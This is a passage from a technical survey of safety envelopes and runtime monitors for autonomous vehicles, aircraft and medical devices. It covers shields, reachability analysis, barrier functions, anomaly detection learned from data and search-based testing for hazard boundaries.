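The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last is its braking distance from the higher speed. At 20 metres per second, with A = 1 m/s², B = 4 m/s² and T = 1 second, at least 75.6 metres must remain. Braking at once would take only 50 metres. A train with 60 metres left is therefore still safe, but it may no longer accelerate.

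The theorem is that, from any permitted start, the train never passes e, however often the cycle of control and motion repeats and whichever permitted option the controller takes each time. A simulation can only sample these runs. The proof covers them all by means of a loop invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, implies safety and survives every cycle. Here it is

x + v²/(2B) ≤ e,

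which means that the train would stop in time if it braked now. It implies safety because a braking distance is never negative. It survives braking because x then grows exactly as fast as the remaining braking distance shrinks, so their sum stays constant. It survives acceleration because the left side grows throughout the cycle, and the condition for accelerating already limits the value it can reach after the full T seconds.

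When the condition holds, the controller may choose either option. The proof covers both, and therefore any method of choosing between them, including a neural network, so the proved controller can serve as a shield. Engineers can train a network by trial and error to drive quickly, save energy and keep passengers comfortable. In each cycle, the shield checks the inequality using the measured position and speed. If the inequality fails and the network selects acceleration, the shield brakes instead.

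Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, call this a post-shield, because it overrides an action after the learner has chosen it. A pre-shield removes the unsafe options beforehand. Either kind can also protect the machine during training, when the learner tries random actions. If the machine and its surroundings have a finite number of states, software can compute a maximally permissive shield, which blocks only actions that could lead to a violation. For systems that mix discrete control with continuous motion, the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm solves every case, so engineers have to simplify the dynamics or accept a shield that blocks some harmless actions.

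The train's shield relies on fixed values of A and B. If the engineers know the brakes only roughly, they have to assume weak ones, and the train drives more cautiously than it needs to. (Feng and colleagues go on to let the train refine such values from measurements while it runs.)

### Computing the boundary on a grid

The car and the train move in a straight line, so their boundaries can be written as a formula. For more complicated motion, engineers can compute the boundary numerically with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents the method as a game. One player controls the machine and tries to keep it out of a failure set, such as all positions within five miles of another aircraft. The other player controls the disturbance, which may be the wind or the other aircraft's pilot, and tries to force the machine in. The disturbance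 is allowed to react instantly to the control. Wind does not do this, but it could happen to be the worst possible wind for the control chosen, and the guarantee has to cover that case.

Let g(x) be the distance from state x to the failure set, negative inside it. The value V(x, t) is the smallest margin that occurs between time t and the end of the horizon, at time 0, when both players do their best. It satisfies

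∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(x, 0) = g(x) and H = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

Here u is the control, d is the disturbance, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. H is the fastest rate at which the control can raise V against the worst disturbance. The software starts from g and steps backwards in time over a grid of states. Where H is negative, even the best control cannot stop the margin from shrinking, so V falls. The minimum with zero keeps V from rising again, so the computation never reclassifies a lost state as safe.

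The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the disturbance can force a failure within the horizon. All other states make up the envelope. For the car and the wall, the computation would produce the boundary v²/(2b) without anyone deriving it by hand. It also provides a fallback, which is to apply the control that achieves the maximum in H at the edge of the envelope.

The drawback is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 51 points per variable, two variables need 2,601 points, four need 6.8 million, and eight need about 46 trillion. Engineers have usually computed the tube in advance, often over minutes or hours, and stored it as a table. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, compute it during operation on a single workstation graphics card. Their program solves a three-variable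 pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. At such speeds a robot could recompute its envelope whenever the wind or the obstacles change. But Weekly and Bayen stress that the exponential growth remains, and beyond four variables they recommend splitting the system into smaller parts or approximating V with a neural network. A network is fast to evaluate but harder to certify.

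In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that a standard theorem needed an extra condition on the disturbance. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right, with nothing in between. The old theorem there counts some boundary states as lost even though the controller can escape from them. This error is on the cautious side, and Hirsch and colleagues see no immediate concern for practitioners.

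### Barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the grid with a single formula. Engineers look for a function h of the state that is positive inside the envelope and zero on its edge. Following the definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), with the usual linear choice for the right-hand side, every state must have some permitted control u for which

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

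The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. So h may fall, but only more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at the edge of the envelope it may not fall at all. Obeying the inequality therefore makes the envelope invariant. A safety filter enforces the inequality by replacing the main controller's proposed action with the closest action that satisfies it.

For the car and the wall, a suitable function is h = s − v²/(2b), the distance s to the wall minus the braking distance. The inequality limits the car's acceleration to b(αh/v − 1). With a braking deceleration of b = 8 m/s², a speed of v = 20 m/s and α = 0.5 per second, the car may still accelerate by up to 3 m/s² at 80 metres from the wall. At 60 metres it must brake with at least 1 m/s², and at 25 metres it must brake fully. The train's shield allows any choice until it suddenly imposes full braking,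 whereas this filter lowers the acceleration limit gradually. A larger α would make it intervene later and more sharply.

The more obvious choice, h = s, does not work because the distance shrinks at the current speed, which the brakes cannot change instantly, so the control does not appear in the inequality. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirement that it appear as h having relative degree one, and point to extended versions of the method for functions that do not meet it.

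The filter solves a small optimisation problem for the current state only, so it avoids the exponential growth in computation that comes with a grid. Much of the difficulty is instead in finding h. Engineers could construct h systematically if the motors and brakes had unlimited strength, but real limits make this hard. The general solution is again a Hamilton-Jacobi value function. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) explicitly links the two methods.

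A poorly chosen h can leave the filter with no permissible action, because meeting the safety conditions would take more than the actuators can deliver. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, give tests that rule this out in advance, though only for linear systems. A filter can also keep a machine safe but prevent it from completing its task. For example, a robot that stops in front of an obstacle and never goes around it still satisfies the inequality. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how filters can bring a machine to rest in the wrong place, trap it in an endless loop or let it drift away without bound.

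### A pilot who tried to break the limits

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report what they believe to be the first use of barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight controllers, including AI ones. According to The Air Current, a trade publication, it already had a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors over 200 limits. Systems that intervene when a limit trips often abandon the task for a backup manoeuvre. Singletary and colleagues instead wanted a filter that would let the aircraft operate right at its limits.

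Their model of the aircraft has eight state variables, far too many for a grid. They therefore began with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. A state belongs to the envelope if the aircraft, starting the turn there, would break no limit on the way and would complete it within a set time. Testing this takes one simulated trajectory. Let h be the smallest margin along that trajectory. The filter then sends the aircraft the command

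(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh),

where the constant β determines how early the backup begins to matter. Far from any limit λ is close to zero and the pilot flies freely. At the edge λ is 1, so the backup flies alone, and from there it is safe by construction. The proof relies on the aircraft remaining safe once it has completed the turn. The price of this shortcut is permissiveness, because the envelope leaves out states that only some other manoeuvre could save.

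In September 2024 the team flew 14 test points in five flights, with a human pilot instructed to violate the limits. The aircraft stayed between the 18,700-foot floor and the 22,700-foot ceiling, and it never crossed a virtual fence, even when the pilot commanded rolls towards it. In the altitude test the pilot kept partial control throughout. The handling was imperfect, as the aircraft bobbed gently when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and the filter intervened rather far from the floor.

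The load factor went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 by fractions of a unit. In the simplified model, the load factor follows the command with a delay and never overshoots, so the engineers had only capped the command. The theorem was correct for that model, but the real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and did overshoot. An extra margin or a better model would probably fix this particular fault.

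Fourteen test points provide little evidence about rare failures, and none involved a learned controller. But the proof places only mild mathematical conditions on the commands being filtered, so it would apply to a neural network's commands much as it does to a hostile pilot's.

### What the proofs take for granted

Every guarantee in this family depends on assumptions about the machine's dynamics, other people's behaviour and the accuracy of the measurements. In *Towards proving runtime properties of data-driven systems using safety envelopes*, Breese, Kopsaftopoulos and Varela (2019) describe a "formal safety envelope" that records which proved properties hold under which assumptions. Engineers can derive monitors from it that show which properties still apply in the current state. They tried the idea on a system that uses wing sensors to detect a stall, and verified part of it.

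Such proofs also depend on assumptions about the starting state. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) proves that a car under neural control on a highway does not collide, provided it does not start in a state where a collision is already inevitable.

In RSS, the main assumption about other drivers is that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If it brakes harder, the proof no longer applies and the cars may collide. The rear car can't know how good the front car's brakes are. If b_max were unlimited, the rear car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the safe distance in the example would grow from 56.5 metres to 81.5. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic and argue that regulators should set the values. Although the physics is exact, the envelope therefore depends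 partly on a decision about how much risk to accept.

Assumptions about dynamics are easier to monitor. Strauss and Mitsch leave out tyre friction because including it would make the equations much harder to solve. They use ModelPlex to derive a monitor from the verified model. The monitor compares successive measurements and raises an alarm if the change between them is impossible under the model. After such an alarm, the proof no longer applies, even to the fallback. Könighofer and colleagues describe a design by Fulton and Platzer that therefore lets the learner also choose actions outside the verified set once the surroundings stop behaving as modelled.

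*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applied the same idea to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The component that steers the car along a planned path was too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii proved the safety of a simplified model and then checked recordings from two simulators for moments when the software departed from it. In these runs, Autoware reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. A proof about the model applies to the software only with tolerances of roughly that size.

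The accuracy of measurements is harder to prove. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines proof and testing for an emergency braking system with three distance sensors. Its developers proved the safety filter correct in Lean 4, a general-purpose proof checker. They also proved that the perceived distance is accurate whenever the radar and the laser sensor perform as their manufacturers promise. Two accurate sensors are enough because the system takes the median of the three readings. For conditions that the manufacturers' promises don't cover, the developers relied on simulation, with a target confidence of 99.9 per cent.

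A proof can also succeed because of a faulty assumption in the model. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) examines models that assume obstacles never appear closer than the car's braking distance. That distance depends on the car's own speed, and the logic discards every run that breaks an assumption. A controller that drives much too fast can therefore be proved safe, because the runs in which it would crash are discarded. The paper gives formulas that engineers can prove alongside the main theorem to check whether their model has this flaw.

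## Learning limits from normal operation

Every proof in the previous section began with equations of motion. Engineers often lack equations that are both accurate and simple enough to analyse, but they can usually run the machine and record its sensors. In the inductive approach, they build the envelope from those recordings. Tiwari and colleagues assume only a rough idea of what each sensor measures, with no knowledge of the vehicle's dynamics or sensor noise.

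Supporters also argue that records capture interactions that analysts miss. On the robot that Tiwari and colleagues used, two instruments that should have reported the same turning rate almost never agreed. Noise, instrument mounting, terrain and the robot's own manoeuvres all affected the readings. A rule requiring the two rates to be equal would have triggered an alarm almost constantly.

An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose and doses insulin automatically. According to Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta (2020), in *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces*, the patient's sensitivity to insulin varies with meals, exercise and mental state, and the manufacturer can't reproduce that variation at the design stage. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*,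 say that engineers mostly turn to machine learning because nobody can fully specify the operating conditions.

### Keeping the relations that barely vary

Tiwari and colleagues designed their algorithm to detect attacks like the false GPS signals that may have helped Iran capture an American drone in 2011. They record n quantities at m moments and arrange the readings in a matrix Y, with one row per moment and one column per quantity. A direction v is a list of n weights, one for each quantity, and Yv lists the weighted sum of the readings at each moment.

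The algorithm computes the eigenvectors of YᵀY, which are the directions that this matrix stretches without turning. The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue. For an eigenvector v of length 1,

‖Yv‖² = vᵀYᵀYv = λ,

so λ is the sum of the squares of the numbers in Yv. If λ is small, the weighted sum stayed close to zero throughout the recording, which means that the readings obeyed a relation. If λ is large, the sum varied widely.

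The algorithm keeps only the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.2. For each eigenvector v it keeps, the smallest and largest numbers in Yv become the bounds. The envelope contains every set of readings that satisfies all the bounds, so it contains the whole recording. Principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, instead keeps the directions with large eigenvalues.

Suppose the data has two columns, "change in speed" and "acceleration × time", both in metres per second. With perfect sensors and steadily changing acceleration, the columns would be equal and the direction [1; −1] would have an eigenvalue of zero. Real sensors might give the samples (1.0, 1.1), (2.0, 1.9) and (−1.0, −1.0). Multiplying each sample by [1; −1] gives −0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the bounds are −0.1 and 0.1. If an attacker then inflates the accelerometer's reading so that the next sample is (1.0,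 3.0), its value is −2.0 and the monitor raises an alarm.

A sample of (20, 20) has the value 0 and passes, although the vehicle's speed has just jumped by 72 km/h. So does (−20, −20), which is roughly what the sensors would record if the vehicle hit a wall at that speed and they survived. (With only three samples, the computed eigenvector is about half a degree away from [1; −1], which is enough to matter at values as large as 20. A longer recording would reduce this error.)

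The direction [1; 1] would catch both samples. The three recorded samples have values between −2.0 and 3.9 in that direction, and (20, 20) has a value of 40. But its eigenvalue is about 11.8, so the algorithm discards the direction by design. The bounds in that direction reflect only how hard the vehicle happened to accelerate and brake during the recording, and a normal run with a faster start would exceed them. When Tiwari and colleagues kept such directions, false alarms increased.

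The method therefore detects inconsistency between sensors and deliberately drops limits on magnitude, which make up almost all of an aircraft's flight envelope.

### One robot and five modes

A vehicle's readings obey different relations when it is standing still than when it is turning at speed. A single envelope wide enough for all of these relations would let many attacks through, so Tiwari and colleagues learn a separate one for each mode of operation. Their algorithm processes the samples in time order. It widens an existing envelope to include any sample that lies inside it or only just outside it. If three samples in a row lie outside by more than 10 per cent of the envelope's width, it learns a new envelope from 20 samples. The monitor then accepts any reading that fits at least one of the envelopes.

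The algorithm finds only linear relations, and latitude and longitude have no linear relation to speed. Engineers can work around this by computing a new quantity, called a virtual sensor, from the raw readings. For instance, the distance travelled since the last sample should be proportional to speed. Tiwari and colleagues also sorted the quantities into six small groups, such as GPS speed with wheel speed. When a relation fails, any sensor in its group could be at fault, and comparing the failed relations narrows the list. Choosing the virtual sensors and groups requires some of the expert knowledge that the method was meant to do without.

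They tested the method on a LandShark, an electric ground robot with GPS, wheel sensors and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and turning. The algorithm learned five modes, the first of which was standing still, from about 800 seconds of driving. The team then added constant offsets to the sensor data in two further recordings of about 200 seconds each. The table gives the smallest offset the monitor detected in three configurations.

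| Falsified reading | Small groups, 100 ms between samples | One large group, 100 ms | Small groups, 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS position | about 8 m | about 8 m | about 8 m |
| Speed from the wheels | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| Turning rate from the wheels | 3 rad/s | none (3 rad/s missed) | 3 rad/s |
| Turning rate from the inertial unit | none (100 rad/s missed) | 10 rad/s | 5 rad/s |
| Acceleration from the inertial unit | 10 m/s² | none (10 m/s² missed) | 5 m/s², with very low confidence |
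| False alarms | none | about 3 in 200 seconds | none |

In the first configuration, the monitor missed an offset of 100 radians per second, or nearly 16 turns per second. The inertial unit's turning rate contained so many large spikes that the eigenvalue exceeded the 0.2 threshold in many modes, so the algorithm discarded the relation. Raising the threshold restored the relation but caused ordinary spikes to trigger alarms. Averaging over 500 milliseconds smoothed the spikes enough to make the relation useful. Separate modes also mattered, because a monitor with one envelope for all driving missed every GPS attack and raised false alarms.

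The experiment shows that the method can work with very little data, but it is only weak evidence about error rates. The test recordings total less than seven minutes, and the robot performed much the same manoeuvres as in training. A monitor that raises several false alarms an hour could easily raise none in seven minutes.

### Setting the threshold

When the smallest and largest recorded values serve as bounds, a single spike can determine a bound, and the engineers can't say how often normal operation will exceed it. Conformal anomaly detection replaces such bounds with a threshold that has a known false-alarm rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain the procedure, which works with any detector that gives unusual records higher scores. The engineers train the detector on some of the normal records and set aside n others for calibration.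 For a new record with score S, they compute

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least S) / (n + 1)

and raise an alarm if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept.

With 99 calibration records and α = 0.05, the alarm sounds if no more than four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. A normal record then triggers an alarm with probability at most α, provided the order of the 100 records carries no information, an assumption called exchangeability. Under this assumption, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 5 per cent chance of being among the top five. The guarantee holds for any detector and any number of calibration records.

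Setting the limit at the highest calibration score is the special case α = 1/(n + 1). Tiwari and colleagues set their bounds in a similar way, but the guarantee does not apply because they use the same data to find the relations and to set the bounds.

Even with a low false-alarm rate of α = 0.001 per record, a monitor that checks ten records per second could raise 36 false alarms an hour. It also needs at least 999 calibration records, because a p-value computed from n calibration records can't fall below 1/(n + 1). Engineers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of m records, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k records with the smallest p-values. In Hennhöfer and colleagues' demonstration on a standard set of space-shuttle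 data, with 1,000 calibration records and a target of 20 per cent, 18 per cent of the alarms were false and the detector found 99 per cent of the anomalies. A monitor in a moving car has to judge each record as it arrives, and the versions that do this are more conservative.

Exchangeability is also doubtful for a moving machine, because readings taken a tenth of a second apart resemble each other. Hennhöfer and colleagues point to extensions that relax the assumption. A more basic limitation for safety is that the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed anomalies, so even a detector that assigned scores at random would satisfy it.

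### Monitoring the neurons

A camera image has too many pixels for useful bounds on each one, so engineers often monitor the neural network that processes the image. Bahi Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, record the lowest and highest value that each monitored neuron takes on the training images. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. Images of the same class can differ a lot, so the team groups the images in each class that activate similar neurons and builds a box for each group. A new image's score is the number of neurons whose values fall outside the best-fitting box for its predicted class.

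Many image networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Monitoring every position would raise alarms whenever an object moved within the frame. One monitor therefore tracks only each filter's lowest response, its highest response and the fraction of positions where its response is positive. It stays small however many training images there are, whereas nearest-neighbour methods have to store examples for comparison. The monitor performed strongly on standard image-classification benchmarks.

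A box limits the size of each quantity but ignores relations between quantities. With the three samples from the earlier example, a single box would allow changes in speed between −1.0 and 2.0 and values of acceleration × time between −1.0 and 1.9. It would reject (1.0, 3.0) and (20, 20), but it would accept (2.0, −1.0), where one sensor shows the vehicle speeding up and the other shows it braking. Several smaller boxes reduce this problem.

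Monitoring a network's activations can help when its output contains no warning. *TRIM* (2026), which presents an activation monitor for 3D object detection, points out that if a detector misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no detection whose confidence a monitor could check.

But a network can produce an unusual activation pattern and still give the right answer. Dario and colleagues, who work on finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft, distinguish inputs that are unlike the training data from inputs on which the network fails. A network may handle an unfamiliar image well or fail on a familiar one, so unfamiliarity is at best a rough indicator of error.

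### Learning the operational design domain

Engineers can also learn the operational design domain from records. Experts can often state the range of each condition but not how the conditions depend on each other, for example how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a smooth bump αᵢ on each recorded state. The bump has a height of 1 at that state and falls towards zero with distance. They combine the bumps into

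α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x)),

which is close to 1 near any recorded state and close to 0 far from all of them. A state belongs to the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold, which the team sets by conformal calibration. Bumps are wider where records are dense and narrower around isolated ones, so a single odd record adds little to the domain.

The team tested the method on preliminary versions of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, because its true domain is known. They built a domain for vertical manoeuvres from 622,110 recorded states and checked it on a million others, using a threshold that should exclude at most 10 per cent of normal states. More than 99 per cent of the states it accepted belonged to the true domain, but it accepted only 59 per cent of the test states in the true domain. For horizontal manoeuvres, it accepted only 46 per cent of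 them. The 10 per cent limit applies to states like the recorded ones, and many of the test states came from parts of the true domain that the recordings did not cover.

In another test, the team declared one region of the vertical domain out of bounds. The convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, wrongly accepted 55 per cent of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent after the team gave it examples from the region marked as forbidden. Providing those examples required knowing that the region was forbidden.

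Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their domain reflects where the data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It includes any dangerous conditions in the records and excludes harmless conditions that never occurred.

None of the methods described so far can establish where a system would be harmed, because they all use normal data, which engineers selected for containing no harm. These data show only where the system has been and which relations held there.

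### Adding a definition of harm

To learn an envelope of safe states, engineers have to add a definition of harm and a way to predict what happens outside the recorded states. Lamrani and colleagues do this for the artificial pancreas by learning a hybrid automaton, a model with several modes, differential equations for how the state changes and conditions for switching between modes. Their software works in four steps:

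- It looks for abrupt changes in the recorded signals, which in their example divided the recording into 12 segments.
- It groups similar changes, which reduced the 12 segments to three modes: background dosing, braking and a correction dose.
- It fits the dosing rule for each mode and the equations for glucose and insulin. For one mode it recovered the device's actual rule, an infusion rate of 0.5G + 44.75 at glucose level G.
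- It works out the conditions under which the device switches modes.

A separate program then computes every state that the learned model can reach. The engineers compare these states with those the manufacturer's model can reach and with the dangerous glucose levels, which are below 60 or above 180 milligrams per decilitre. Those limits come from medicine, not from the recordings. If the learned model can pass either limit by more than the likely error of the learning process, the engineers conclude that the device is unsafe as patients actually use it.

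In the evaluation, the two sets of reachable states were almost identical. The paper's abstract reports a clear safety violation, but the evaluation does not. The evidence is also thin, because the glucose readings and meals came from patient data but the insulin signals came from a simulator set up for a single subject. The approach can still predict what would happen in states the device has not visited, which a box around the data cannot, but only if the fitted equations also hold there. The learned model will lack any mode that the device never entered during the recording.

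Engineers can use expert demonstrations to learn the barrier function h, which the previous section described as difficult to find. They record the states an expert visits and the actions the expert takes, then fit h, for instance as a neural network, to meet three conditions. The function must be positive at the visited states and negative in a thin shell around them, and the expert's action at each visited state must satisfy the barrier inequality, which limits how fast h can fall. If the records are dense enough and h is smooth enough, the engineers can prove that the conditions also hold between the recorded states. They still need equations of motion, or a learned substitute with a known error, to calculate how fast h falls.

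The shell counts as unsafe only because the expert never went there. If an expert drove towards a wall many times and always left enough room to stop by braking gently at 3 m/s², the learned envelope would limit the car to about 7.7 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall, although it could brake hard enough to stop from 12.6. This error is cautious, but treating the commuter who follows 15 metres behind another car as an expert would produce a dangerous one, because nobody could tell from the three conditions that the gap is too short.

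A simulator can supply the failures that records of normal operation lack, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to learn which of several neural controllers is safest in a given context, such as a combination of weather, time of day and type of road. Engineers specify a safety requirement, for instance that the car must stay in its lane. The learning algorithm repeatedly picks a context and a controller, runs them in the simulator and checks whether the car breaks the requirement. It uses the results to estimate each controller's probability of failure in each context. The monitor then selects the controller with the lowest estimate, or a verified fallback if none can be trusted.

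In two simulated driving scenarios, this improved both safety and performance over methods that ignored context. The paper also proves a limit on how much worse the learned monitor can be than the best monitor of the same form, a logistic regression on the context. This limit is reassuring only if such a regression fits the controllers' real failures.

Two members of the team had earlier helped to learn a similar monitor for a simulated aircraft that used a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. From 500 simulated runs, the software learned a decision tree that raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. The aircraft still left the runway in places where long skid marks hid the centreline. It stopped doing so once the monitor also received information about skid marks. (Other methods search a simulator for failures deliberately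 instead of waiting for them to turn up.)

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that unfamiliar states can be safe. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of these settings, the network kept the pole up even though the motion was very unlike anything in training.

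Their own monitor predicts whether the system will break a stated safety rule. For a small simulated racing car, the rule is to stay more than 0.3 metres from the walls. A neural network forecasts the car's path over the next five steps, and the monitor calculates the smallest margin along that path. It raises an alarm if the margin is less than an allowance C for errors in the forecast. Adaptive conformal prediction sets C from recent errors with the update

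δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).

Here δ is the share of forecasts whose error may exceed the allowance, δₜ is the working value at step t, γ is a small constant, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. After such an error δₜ falls, which makes the next allowance larger. In the long run, errors exceed the allowance in a share δ of the steps, even if the new data look nothing like the old. But this share is an average over time, and in the tests the steps with excessive errors tended to cluster at difficult places such as sharp corners.

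The team then removed five of the car's 21 laser beams, a condition not included in the controller's training. A monitor using the forecasts without any allowance caught 48 per cent of the coming violations, and one with ordinary conformal prediction caught 56 per cent. The adaptive version caught 94 per cent when the team also retrained the forecasting network on its largest errors. Across these three monitors, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100 per cent to 85 and then 76. On a simulated track with five other cars, the adaptive monitor with retraining caught 98 per cent of violations, but only 59 per cent of its alarms were correct.

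Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the car's exact state and the exact position of every obstacle, so these results show how well it predicts danger when perception is perfect.

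## Searching for the boundary by testing

Several research groups argue that engineers have to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour with tests that fail as well as tests that succeed, because neither a list of hazards nor a record of normal operation shows where that boundary is.

The example of the car 10 metres from the wall shows how much failures help in locating the boundary. Suppose nobody knows the formula for braking distance, but a simulator can show whether the car stops in time. The car is safe at 0 metres per second and crashes at 30. If the engineers test 15, then 7.5, then 11.25, and keep halving the gap between the fastest safe speed and the slowest crash, eight tests place the limit between 12.54 and 12.66 metres per second. A thousand successful stops from below 10 metres per second would leave the limit anywhere above 10.

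Halving the search range works for one quantity, but researchers at the University of Ottawa and elsewhere tested a driving system with 29. Trying only two values of each would take 537 million simulations, or about 5,100 years at five minutes per simulation, so the search has to be selective.

### Two populations that evolve together

In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) look for the hazard boundary of a learned component, which is the combinations of driving scenario and component behaviour at which the whole car starts to break a safety rule. Both the scenario and the behaviour matter, since a network that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian does no harm if the car stops anyway. The researchers consider HAZOP and similar methods insufficient for finding these combinations, because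 the components interact in complicated ways and the learned ones are opaque.

Sharifi and colleagues' method, MLCSHE, feeds invented network outputs to the rest of the car and checks what happens. Because it doesn't test a particular network, the boundary remains usable after engineers retrain the network, provided the rest of the car stays the same. However, the search may explore mistakes no real network would make. Sharifi and colleagues argue that including such mistakes does no harm because they will never occur in operation, but testing them does use up simulations.

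The boundary can't be a sharp line, because the simulator moves pedestrians at random and two nearly identical situations may end differently. Sharifi and colleagues instead call a region unsafe if more than a share p of the combinations in it break the rule. For each combination tested, MLCSHE takes all the tested combinations within a set distance and computes a confidence interval, from L to U, for the share that break the rule. The score is

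max(|U − p|, |L − p|) / max(p, 1 − p).

A low score means that the combination is near the boundary and that enough of its neighbours have run to make this fairly certain. With p = 0.05, an interval from 0.05 to 0.15 scores 0.105, while one from 0.4 to 0.6 scores 0.579.

MLCSHE searches for low scores with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly keeps, mixes and randomly alters its best candidates. A standard genetic algorithm would treat scenario and behaviour as one candidate with 29 numbers. MLCSHE keeps two populations:

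- A scenario has seven numbers, which set the road, the route, the density of pedestrians, the time of day and the weather.
- A component behaviour has 22 numbers, 11 for each of two obstacles that the network supposedly detects. They set the obstacle's type and where and when it enters and leaves the camera image. The program moves it in a straight line in between, because in early trials with free movement the obstacles wandered about unrealistically.

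The program scores scenarios and behaviours by simulating them in pairs. It pairs each scenario with several behaviours, and each behaviour with several scenarios, then gives each scenario and behaviour the best score that any of its pairs achieved. It keeps the best member of each population and a few dissimilar random ones unchanged, and uses them as partners in the next round.

Sharifi and colleagues tried this on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. The component was the obstacle detector, the rule was to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead, and p was 0.1. They ran each method ten times, with 1,300 simulations per run. The table gives the average number of boundary points found, counting only points separated from each other by more than 20 per cent of the greatest possible distance.

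| Score below | Random search | Standard genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

Here, a score below 0.10 means that the whole confidence interval lies between 1 and 19 per cent. At this threshold, MLCSHE found three times as many points as the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm found more at 0.03, probably because it concentrates its simulations in a small part of the space. No method could have reached 0.01, since an interval that narrow takes roughly 4,000 simulations in a single neighbourhood. The measure also slightly disadvantages random search, because an isolated test exactly on the boundary scores badly until other tests land near it.

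These are counts rather than shares of the boundary, because nobody knows how long it is. MLCSHE was still finding new points when it ran out of simulations, so much of the boundary probably remained unfound. With p at 0.1, up to a tenth of the combinations in a region on the "safe" side may break the rule. An engineer would want a much lower figure before treating the region as an envelope of safe states, though the figure isn't an accident rate, because the component's mistakes are invented.

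A list of boundary points also doesn't provide a monitor by itself. Sharifi's thesis, *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2024), adds a separate monitor, a neural network that uses the operating context to predict whether the component's behaviour is about to lead to a violation.

### Aiming the next test at the edge

SYSAI, a tool from a group at NASA's Ames Research Center, keeps the real network and instead uses active learning to reduce the number of simulations. It fits a statistical model to the tests run so far, uses the model to choose the next test, runs that test in the simulator, updates the model and repeats. The model is a collection of decision trees, each of which divides the space of conditions into regions and makes a simple prediction in each. Where the trees' predictions differ, the model's prediction is uncertain.

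Much depends on how the tool chooses. Two classical rules pick the test whose result is most uncertain, or the one that would reduce uncertainty most over the whole space. Both spend many tests far from any boundary. He, in *Analyzing high-dimensional thresholds for fault detection and diagnosis using active learning*, wanted points near the boundary and adapted a rule from level-set estimation, the problem of finding where an unknown function crosses a given value. The function here is close to 1 where the system succeeds and close to 0 where it fails, so the boundary is where it equals 0.5. The value of testing a point is

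I = ε² − min{(y − 0.5)², ε²}, with ε = ασ.

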